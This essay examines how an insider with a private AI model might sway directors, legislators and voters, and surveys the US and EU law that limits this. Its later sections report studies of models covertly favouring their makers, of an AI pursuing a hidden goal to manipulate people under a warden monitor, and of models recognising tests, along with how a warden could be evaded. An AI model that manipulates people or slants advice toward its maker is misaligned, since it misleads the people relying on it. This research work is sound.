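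Money seems to have less influence on policy than many people assume. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington. Policy on most of them didn't change over four years. The side with more resources had little advantage on average, partly because both sides often included rich and poor groups working together. The existing policies already reflected earlier victories by powerful groups.

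AI regulation has a similar mix of supporters and opponents. Anthropic supported SB 53 while trade groups representing Google and Meta fought it, and wealthy donors backed both sides in the Bores race. But a company that wants no new law starts with an advantage because it is defending existing policy.

A simple model of contests shows what extra effort might be worth. Suppose two sides put effective effort *x* and *y* into a fight, and the first side's chance of winning is:

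*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

The number *r* measures how much effort matters. If *r* is 1 and the sides start equal, an insider whose private model doubles her effective effort raises her chance of winning from 50% to 67%. If *r* is 0.1, which is closer to the general pattern Baumgartner and colleagues found, her chance rises only to 51.7%. If both sides double their effort, their chances stay the same.

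AI might matter more than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the research measured ordinary resources, such as money and staff, and a very good strategist may help more than another dozen lobbyists. Second, it mainly measured whether policy moved in the direction each side wanted. Companies may have more influence over details that few outsiders follow, like the threshold for counting as a large developer or which trade secrets a report can omit. The RAISE Act passed despite the industry's opposition, but with much smaller fines.

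### Who explains the technology to governments?

AI companies also have the advantage of knowing more about their models than anyone else does. A legislator can learn about taxes from many sources, but only a developer's staff can say in detail what an unreleased model does. Governments also invite industry leaders to advise them directly. Issue One notes that the White House's AI advisory council includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main donors. Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). The companies' existing practices therefore became the starting point for the state's requirements.

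Officials also have advisers other than companies. After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, Newsom asked outside experts for recommendations, and SB 53 drew directly on their report. Rivals can also contradict each other, as Anthropic and the trade groups did over SB 53. Official testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can examine models themselves. Quartz reports that Trump has asked companies to let the US government review new models for 30 days before public release.

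These other sources have gaps that matter for private models. The American review is voluntary and comes before public release, so a company could keep a model in-house without submitting it. Rival companies disagree about many things, but they all have reasons to want low fines and trade secret protection, and none can describe another company's internal models. Independent advice can also be dropped during negotiations. California's experts recommended outside assessments and legislators put them in the bill, but the final law left them out.

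## What influence does the law forbid?

Long-standing laws on company directors, fraud, bribery and elections limit an insider more than most of the new AI safety laws do. They mainly forbid lying, paying and impersonating, so whether an insider breaks them depends largely on how the insider uses the model. Four test cases cover most of the possible uses: a true memo that AI has tailored to one director, a misleading memo to the whole board, letters to a senator from a thousand invented constituents, and calls to voters in a cloned voice.

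### A true, tailored memo

Almost nothing in American law forbids a chief executive from using a private AI model only to pick the arguments for her memo that are most likely to persuade one opposing director, provided the memo is accurate and complete.

Many large American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of these companies owe the company and its shareholders loyalty and care, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, and courts generally defer to the business decisions of directors who meet both duties. Officers such as the chief executive owe the same duties, but neither duty bars her from lobbying a colleague or requires her to disclose any help from AI in writing to that colleague.

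Her personal stake in the restructuring is a bigger legal problem than the memo. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, disinterested directors can protect a deal involving an officer from challenge by approving it in good faith and without gross negligence. They must know the material facts about the officer's interest, so she would have to disclose what she stands to gain.

The same statute "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. A memo that the chief executive signs is an officer's report, and the statute sets no rule about who or what drafts it. But if a director asks a chatbot to criticize the memo, she can't safely rely on its answer in the same way. The law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI* (2026) argues that raw AI output fits this rule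 poorly because no person is accountable for it. Directors have to rely on the people who use and check the AI, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

A director may therefore have more legal protection for relying on her chief executive's AI-written memo than on her own AI's objections to it. She can still use the objections to ask better questions, and Goodwin thinks AI could narrow the information gap between boards and management. She could also hire an expert who uses AI and takes responsibility for the conclusions.

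European company law is mostly national, but Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act is the nearest thing to a general ban on manipulation by AI. It has applied since February 2025, and an authority must establish all four of its conditions.

| Condition | True, tailored memo | Misleading memo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system | Met, if the company is in the EU or the memo is used there | Met, on the same basis |
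| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably not met, unless it exploits a personal weakness | Met, if the AI presents false or misleading information |
| The technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Hard to show, since the director is better informed than before | Likely met, if the falsehood could decide her vote |
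| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Unclear | Possible, for example if shareholders lose a lot of money |

Keeping a model private doesn't avoid the first condition, because *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats building a system for one's own use in the EU as putting it into service. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques during research, but writing to a real director before a real vote would hardly count as research. An official who controls the system could avoid the prohibition more easily, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

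The second condition is the most relevant to tailoring. The guidelines list messages built on someone's personal data as a possible form of manipulation. They also describe lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to judge for herself. A true memo secretly tailored to its reader has some features of both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. However, the Commission says authorities should read the bans narrowly because violations carry the highest fines. A director who votes for a plan after reading accurate arguments has also probably suffered no significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

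National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban on manipulation, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 made the EU's AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. An insider's private assistant would normally be such a system. The amendments did not change the ban on manipulation.

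Privacy law may be a more practical obstacle in Europe. A profile of a director's habits and weaknesses is personal data, so under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation the company needs a lawful reason to compile it and usually has to tell her about it. She can also demand a copy, which could show her how the chief executive prepared the memo, even if the memo was lawful.

### A misleading memo

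If the chief executive deceives her board, Delaware law becomes much more useful to the people she has deceived. Courts there have developed a theory called fraud on the board, which Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2021), in *What Is Fraud on the Board?*, trace to a 1989 case. In one version, a shareholder must show five things:

- A director or officer had a material personal interest in the outcome.
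- The board was inattentive.
- That person deceived the board.
- The deception was material.
- It tainted the board's decision-making.

If a shareholder succeeds, the court stops deferring to the board and requires the defendants to prove that the deal was fair. Shareholders can also sue officers for damages without showing that any of the deceived directors did anything wrong.

A very good private model might make the second element hard to prove, because a board that asked sensible questions and was still fooled doesn't look inattentive. Deceit would also be harder to prove if the model had generated a false, flattering figure and the chief executive hadn't noticed, though Delaware courts can treat reckless indifference to the truth as fraud.

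The sale of the software company Mindbody is one such case. In 2018 its chief executive, Richard Stollmeyer, wanted cash and a quick sale. He met the investment firm Vista before his board had authorized him to explore a sale, and gave the directors only a partial account of the meeting. When Vista formally expressed interest, he waited eight days to tell the full board. Vista used its head start to move faster than other bidders and bought the company for $36.50 a share. The trial judge found that Vista would have paid $37.50 and held Stollmeyer liable for the $1 difference, more than $35 million in total. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that award in *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation* (2024) and agreed that he had kept the board "in the dark".

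Stollmeyer did this without AI and left plenty of evidence. The trial judge believed Vista's notes, Stollmeyer's messages and a podcast interview over his testimony. An executive who asks a model how to mislead her board may leave even better evidence if the logs survive. Goodwin warns that courts may order people to hand over their prompts. In February 2026, a federal court in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with a public AI tool were not legally privileged because his lawyer had not directed him to use it. The same month, a court in Michigan protected the AI queries of a woman representing herself in a lawsuit.

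People who help an insider are harder to hold liable. The Delaware Supreme Court cleared Vista of aiding Stollmeyer's misleading disclosures to shareholders. In 2025 the court held that a buyer is liable for aiding a breach of duty only if the buyer actually knows about the breach and knows that its own conduct is wrongful, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *In re Columbia Pipeline Group Merger Litigation*. Under a similar test, an engineer who set up the chief executive's AI assistant without knowing its purpose would presumably not be liable. But a financial adviser who deceives the board directly can be liable even if no director breached a duty.

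If the restructuring also needs a vote by shareholders of a public company, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 14a-9 applies to the proxy statement, the document that asks for their votes. The rule forbids false or misleading statements of material fact, including omissions that make other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Both the commission and shareholders can enforce the rule. But a memo that goes only to directors isn't a proxy statement, so the rule doesn't help a board that the chief executive misleads in private.

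### A thousand invented constituents

Sending a senator fake letters is hard to prosecute under federal law. The main bribery statute requires someone to corruptly offer or give a federal official something of value to influence an official act, so a dishonest letter isn't a bribe. In 2016 the Supreme Court also narrowed the definition of an official act, holding that arranging a meeting is not enough by itself.

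Federal fraud law doesn't fit well either. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In 2020 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of two New Jersey officials who had closed bridge lanes to punish a mayor, because they weren't after property. Fake letters meant to stop an AI safety bill probably wouldn't qualify as wire fraud, though letters faked to win a subsidy might. In Congress, the federal law against false statements mainly covers administrative paperwork and committee investigations, not ordinary letters about a bill.

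Using real people's names is riskier than inventing constituents, because it can violate state laws on impersonation and fraud, and because real people can complain. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that a campaign paid for by broadband companies had generated about 8.5 million fake comments to a federal agency and half a million fake letters to Congress. This didn't require a language model. Three firms that had supplied the names agreed to pay more than $4 million. The attorney general didn't find that the broadband companies had broken the law, because the evidence didn't show that they knew about the fraud.

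The Lobbying Disclosure Act reveals only some attempts to influence officials. It generally requires registration only when a paid lobbyist contacts officials more than once and spends at least 20% of her time for a client on lobbying, and when spending passes a threshold. A chief executive who calls three senators before a vote may therefore not have to register. Reports name the issues and the chambers or agencies contacted, but not the individual officials or what anyone told them. They also leave out most efforts to get the public to write to officials. The cost of using AI to prepare for a meeting may count toward a company's lobbying expenses. Federal prosecutors can seek civil fines of up to $200,000, and prison sentences if someone knowingly and corruptly breaks the rules.

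Rivals have little recourse because of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court began to develop in 1961. Railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against truckers and disguised much of it as the work of independent groups. The Court held that antitrust law didn't forbid the campaign, despite the deception, because the railroads were seeking government action. Later decisions extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials, and many courts also apply it to other civil claims. The doctrine doesn't protect bribery or "sham" petitions that use the government process itself to hurt a competitor. Courts tolerate lies much less in their own proceedings than in politics.

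The First Amendment's right to petition the government doesn't protect every lie, however. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a man could be sued for libel over letters he had sent to the president. That ruling helps people who are defamed, but it doesn't prevent someone from inventing a thousand voters who oppose a bill, as long as their messages defame no one.

In the EU, lobbyists who join the joint transparency register of the Parliament, Council and Commission promise to identify themselves and the interests they represent. The main penalty for breaking that promise is removal from the register. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act might also apply if AI deceived a member of the European Parliament, but an authority would have to show significant harm. The Commission's guidelines focus on physical, psychological and financial harm, and mention harm to society mainly as something that can accompany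 those types, so a distorted vote might not qualify on its own.

### A cloned voice on the phone

Deceiving voters by phone is much easier to punish in the United States, because the most useful rule doesn't depend on whether the message is true. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Such calls to a mobile phone generally need the recipient's prior consent, even if they are political. The commission and state attorneys general can enforce the law, and recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful. Recipients only have to prove that the voice was artificial and that they had not agreed to the call. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that trial judges need not accept the commission's reading of the law, so a judge could still decide that it doesn't cover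 cloned voices.

The ruling came after thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls two days before the state's January 2024 primary. In the calls, an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he wanted to warn people about AI. The commission fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, and a phone company that carried them paid $1 million. But in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The criminal charges required more proof than the fine did, including proof of his intent.

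More than half the states have passed laws on deceptive AI-made election media. Some ban it close to an election, and others require a label. These laws are vulnerable to legal challenge when they cover satire or ordinary political falsehoods. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that let people sue over deceptive election content, holding that it violated the First Amendment. The challenge came from the maker of a parody video that cloned Kamala Harris's voice. The judge also blocked a California law requiring large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with federal protection for websites. A narrower law against using a candidate's voice to give people the wrong voting date would have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

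European law relies more on disclosure. Since August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, including a cloned voice, must disclose that it is artificial. The Commission also gives voice impersonation as an example of a deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a). The EU regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, requires political ads to carry labels and information about who paid for them. It covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections. Online, political advertisers can use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented. They cannot use profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. An insider could therefore face more restrictions when tailoring a political ad to a million Europeans than when tailoring a memo to one director.

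### Do AI safety laws cover persuasion?

The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closest to the insider's situation. The EU published a code of practice in 2025 to help developers follow them. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation", CSET explains. The code's description of this risk includes using persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behavior of high-stakes decision-makers. A chief executive's campaign against her own board or a minister could fit that description.

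The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who don't follow it must show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The text published by the European Commission (2025) states that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

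These rules still leave room for a private strategist. They require developers to assess and reduce risks, but don't make each manipulative letter illegal. They also apply mainly to models on the European market. Under the AI Act's preamble, the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a tailored letter affects a director's rights.

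California's SB 53 hardly covers influence. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a short list of dangers. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Using AI to win a vote isn't on the list. New York's RAISE Act has the same focus.

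SB 53 limits one kind of persuasion by forbidding developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If an executive lied to a senator about such a risk, her company could face a penalty of up to $1 million, but only California's attorney general could bring the case. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These give officials some information about private models, but not about how persuasive they are.

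### The case for closing the gap, and against

An insider can therefore lawfully ask a private model how to win a vote, which director to see first and what that director fears. She can usually act on the answers too, as long as she tells the truth and obeys privacy law. Inside a company, the main limit may be the duty of loyalty. If she uses the company's computing power and an unreleased model mainly to protect her own job, a shareholder could argue that she is misusing company property, but the shareholder would first have to learn that she had done so.

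One argument for new rules is that the existing ones were written as if the main dangers were lies and bribes. The AI that beat champion debaters seems to have won by saying more, and a rule against false statements doesn't remove that advantage. People also can't take an insider's AI help into account if they don't know about it, and no American law requires the insider to disclose it.

In the United States, the strongest objection to banning truthful but unusually effective AI persuasion comes from a case about tailored sales pitches. Drug companies used records of what individual doctors prescribed to adapt their pitches, and Vermont restricted the practice. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down the restriction by six votes to three, holding that a state can't burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. The objection to a ban on AI persuasion would probably be stronger, because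 courts protect political speech more than advertising. Such a ban would also require someone to decide when persuasion had become too effective, and officials could use that power against their critics. This worry isn't just theoretical, because a judge in California found that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was illegal punishment for public criticism.

Disclosure rules are easier to defend. The Supreme Court upheld mandatory disclosure by lobbyists in 1954, although it has also protected people who hand out anonymous leaflets about a ballot measure. A warning that a chatbot is trying to persuade people protects them better than a label that only says it is AI, so a useful notice to a legislator would say who was using the model and what they wanted, not merely that AI had helped with the letter.

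A simpler option for company boards is to require officers to disclose when they use an unreleased model on a matter before the directors, and to give the directors the same model. This avoids most of the free-speech problem because the First Amendment restricts governments, not a company's instructions to its chief executive. Goodwin already recommends that boards adopt policies on their own use of AI, and this rule would extend such policies to the people trying to persuade them. The directors would need to adopt it before a dispute began, because a chief executive with the votes of five of nine directors could block it.

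## Does the edge survive when rivals have good AI too?

If the directors get the same model as their chief executive, she loses her private edge. But most of an insider's opponents will have to rely on AI they can buy or build. This hurts them more in some skills than in others, because good persuasion and good forecasts depend on more than a good model.

### Is the model the scarce part?

In persuasion, the edge from having a better model may not survive. Post-training has already made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a well-organized campaign can do without the best model if it has training data, preferably conversations labeled with how far they changed someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from their contest with the debaters. A UK AI Security Institute policy stopped them from sharing the rest, partly because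 others could use labeled transcripts to train persuasive models. An AI company could pay for many more such conversations, so its lead in data may outlast its lead in models.

A public model may also refuse to help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. An insider may be able to remove a model's refusals, but a rival can often get around them by switching to another company's model.

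Reach can matter more than data or willingness, because a slightly better model helps a campaign little if it can't get voters to talk to the model. In a boardroom, reach gives neither side an advantage, since the chief executive and her opponents can all call any director.

In strategy and negotiation, outsiders can make up for a weaker model with scaffolding or by finding alternatives to a deal. A scaffold substantially improved the deals that copies of Claude made with each other in the MBA job negotiation, and finding a second supplier can help a buyer more than any bargaining skill.

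### What is a six-month lead worth in forecasting?

Leading forecasting bots mostly run on models that anyone can buy. Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improves a bot as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to Astral Codex Ten. In one example from the blog, FutureSearch charged $8 to estimate the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its AI answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources. Preseen's AI said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. They could all be wrong, but an outsider can evidently get a forecast close to an expert's without a private model.

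The blog's figures from July 2026 allow a rough estimate of what a private lead would add. On Metaculus' scale for comparing models, which differs from its head-to-head scores, the best AI with a good scaffold would have scored about 31 and top professionals 36. Models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. A private model six months ahead would therefore lead by:

6 × 0.9 = 5.4 points

That is about the gap between the best AI and the professionals. By the same calculation, a scaffold worth nine months adds about 8 points.

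| Forecaster | Estimated score in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best public model without a scaffold | 23 |
| Private model six months ahead, without a scaffold | 28 |
| Best public model with a good scaffold | 31 |
| Top professionals | 36 |
| Private model six months ahead, with a good scaffold | 36 |

An insider who typed questions into a private model without a scaffold would do worse than a rival using a public model with a good one. If both had good scaffolds, the insider would keep the full 5-point lead. A head start of three and a half months, like the one Anthropic's staff had with Mythos, would give the insider a lead of only about 3 points.

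The starting figures may be too low for AI. The estimate of what scaffolds add was already about nine months old, and several people in the field thought it understated recent progress. Metaculus' own summer contest showed almost no gap between teams of bots and professionals. In July, forecasters on the site put the chance of a bot winning the summer Metaculus Cup at 15%, and a bot won. If AI had already caught up with the best people, a six-month lead would put an insider about 5 points ahead of them.

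That assumes the trend continues past the human level, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stop there. A private model built for mathematics or coding may also improve more slowly at forecasting than the trend suggests, and newer models may do some of the work that scaffolds do now. But if AI is speeding up its own development, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, six months could soon be worth more than 5 points.

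### The supplier's advantage

Equal access to good AI could weaken powerful groups. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. But they also warn that the companies that supply the AI could still gain influence.

If two campaigns, one for an AI safety bill and one against it, both use the same company's model to talk to voters, neither has an edge. But the company can still help one side, without joining its campaign or keeping a better model for itself, by making the model refuse the other side's requests or argue that side's case a little less well.

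A refusal would be easy to notice, and the campaign could switch to another supplier or an open model. Being able to switch offers less protection if the main suppliers all want the same result, as they might on a bill that would raise their costs. A subtle bias is more dangerous because the campaign might never notice it.

Companies already set rules about political uses of their models. OpenAI, for example, restricts customers' use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. There are good reasons for such a rule, but if a company exempted its own lobbyists, it would have an advantage over every customer who obeyed.

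### Do models favor their makers?

Some AI models favor the company that made them, at least slightly. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favorable each answer was. They then estimated how much more favorable each company's models were to their maker, after adjusting for differences between models and between stories. A score of 1 would mean that the models were always entirely favorable to their own company and entirely unfavorable to the others.

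xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper found no evidence of favoritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the most extreme answers, a user showed Grok 4.3 a post about Grok checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Asked how the user should treat xAI as a result, Grok recommended no changes and praised the company's transparency.

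At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least biased. That may be real progress or a coincidence, but newer models are also better at recognizing tests. The researchers also couldn't tell whether any company had intended the bias, since a model might pick it up from employees' writing, for instance.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in advice. In its test, users mentioned a company they might invest in, then asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google.

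In another test, a user was considering leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful, which is an argument for accepting the duller job. It cited the paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Every paper it cites may be real and relevant, so checking the facts wouldn't reveal the bias.

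These biases were mostly small, and Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude, which makes comparisons with other companies' models somewhat unfair. A model that favors its company also wouldn't necessarily favor the chief executive. If she and the directors disagreed over whether to make her harder to dismiss, both sides could claim to represent the company's interests. An official choosing between Anthropic and a competitor has more reason to worry about these biases.

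The official can use the researchers' method and ask the same question several times with the company names swapped. If the answers change, the model may be biased, though the test won't work if other details reveal the company. Getting a second opinion from a competitor's model is simpler, but that model may be biased too.

### Can a weaker AI protect its user?

An AI adviser could also warn a director or an official that someone is manipulating them. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions after talking to an AI. In two of the four conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could warn them after each message. It couldn't block anything, and the first AI never saw its warnings.

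Adding a warden cut the rate at which the AI got its target decision from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the warden was an older and weaker model. One decision was whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board, when the data suggested that the bold one might pay less. The warden cut the AI's success rate on that decision by 38 percentage points. It helped least with hiring, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

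The warden also made people too suspicious of honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. A board using a warden might reject good restructuring plans as well as bad ones.

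The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations, with models playing the people, to test how good the warden has to be. The manipulative AI was the strongest of three models from one company, and the warden could be any of the three.

| Warden | How often the manipulative AI succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weakest model | 13.5% |
| Middle model | 12.8% |
| Strongest model, equal to the manipulative AI | 10.8% |

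The weakest warden provided almost nine-tenths as much protection as the strongest, which is encouraging for a director who has only a public model. Simply telling the simulated people to be skeptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

However, a weaker adviser may miss what a stronger one would catch. The strongest wardens were reliably better than the weakest, and the difference could grow if an insider's model used subtler methods than the ones tested. The insider could also practice on the model a director uses for advice. A digital twin of the director is a poor copy of her, but if her adviser is a public model, the chief executive could test a hundred letters on it and send one that gets a favorable assessment. To make this harder, the director could use several models and tell nobody which.

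A warden also has trouble with honest persuasion, because a true and well-chosen argument gives it nothing to warn about. It also struggles to notice an omitted fact when none of the documents it reads mention it. To protect a board from a selective memo, an adviser needs access to the company's records as well as the memo.

### What do companies test?

Until April 2025, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of the main dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion may not have met the last criterion, since it usually causes harm gradually. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits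 on political use, and investigations of influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of risks for further research. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators. The replacement measures mostly concern what customers do with released models, so they offer little protection against an executive with a private model.

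Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding "harmful manipulation" to the risks it tracks. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a danger level for models that can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google describes this level as exploratory.

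*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told models to manipulate people's choices on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so a model that does poorly at selling supplements might still be good at swaying a board. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model was more manipulative than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it didn't reach the level that would trigger an alert.

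xAI also assesses harmful manipulation, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Anthropic published research on measuring its models' persuasiveness in 2024, but Mowshowitz noted the following year that other companies' frameworks, unlike OpenAI's original one, had left persuasion out. By signing the EU's code of practice, both Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to assess harmful manipulation.

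### Would outsiders know about an edge?

An insider's edge probably does not survive when rivals have good AI too. Google fully assesses a model before first releasing it outside the company. It runs lighter checks during development, but a model that stays in-house might never get the full assessment. Google also requires its safeguards against misuse only for external release. It considers background checks and limits on access sufficient against misuse by insiders, though neither would stop a chief executive who is entitled to use the model.

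Published test results would only slightly help an insider's opponents tell whether the insider has an edge. The results are for particular models on particular subjects, and reports of unreleased models rarely cover persuasion. Opponents also can't easily infer an edge from the outcome of a contest, since a persuasive letter could be the work of a talented speechwriter. Even the Anthropic employees whose AI got them worse prices didn't seem to notice the disadvantage.

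A director can ask the chief executive in writing which models she used to prepare her proposal, and ask for the logs. A refusal would be a warning sign. If she lied, a court could treat her answer as evidence that she had deceived the board.
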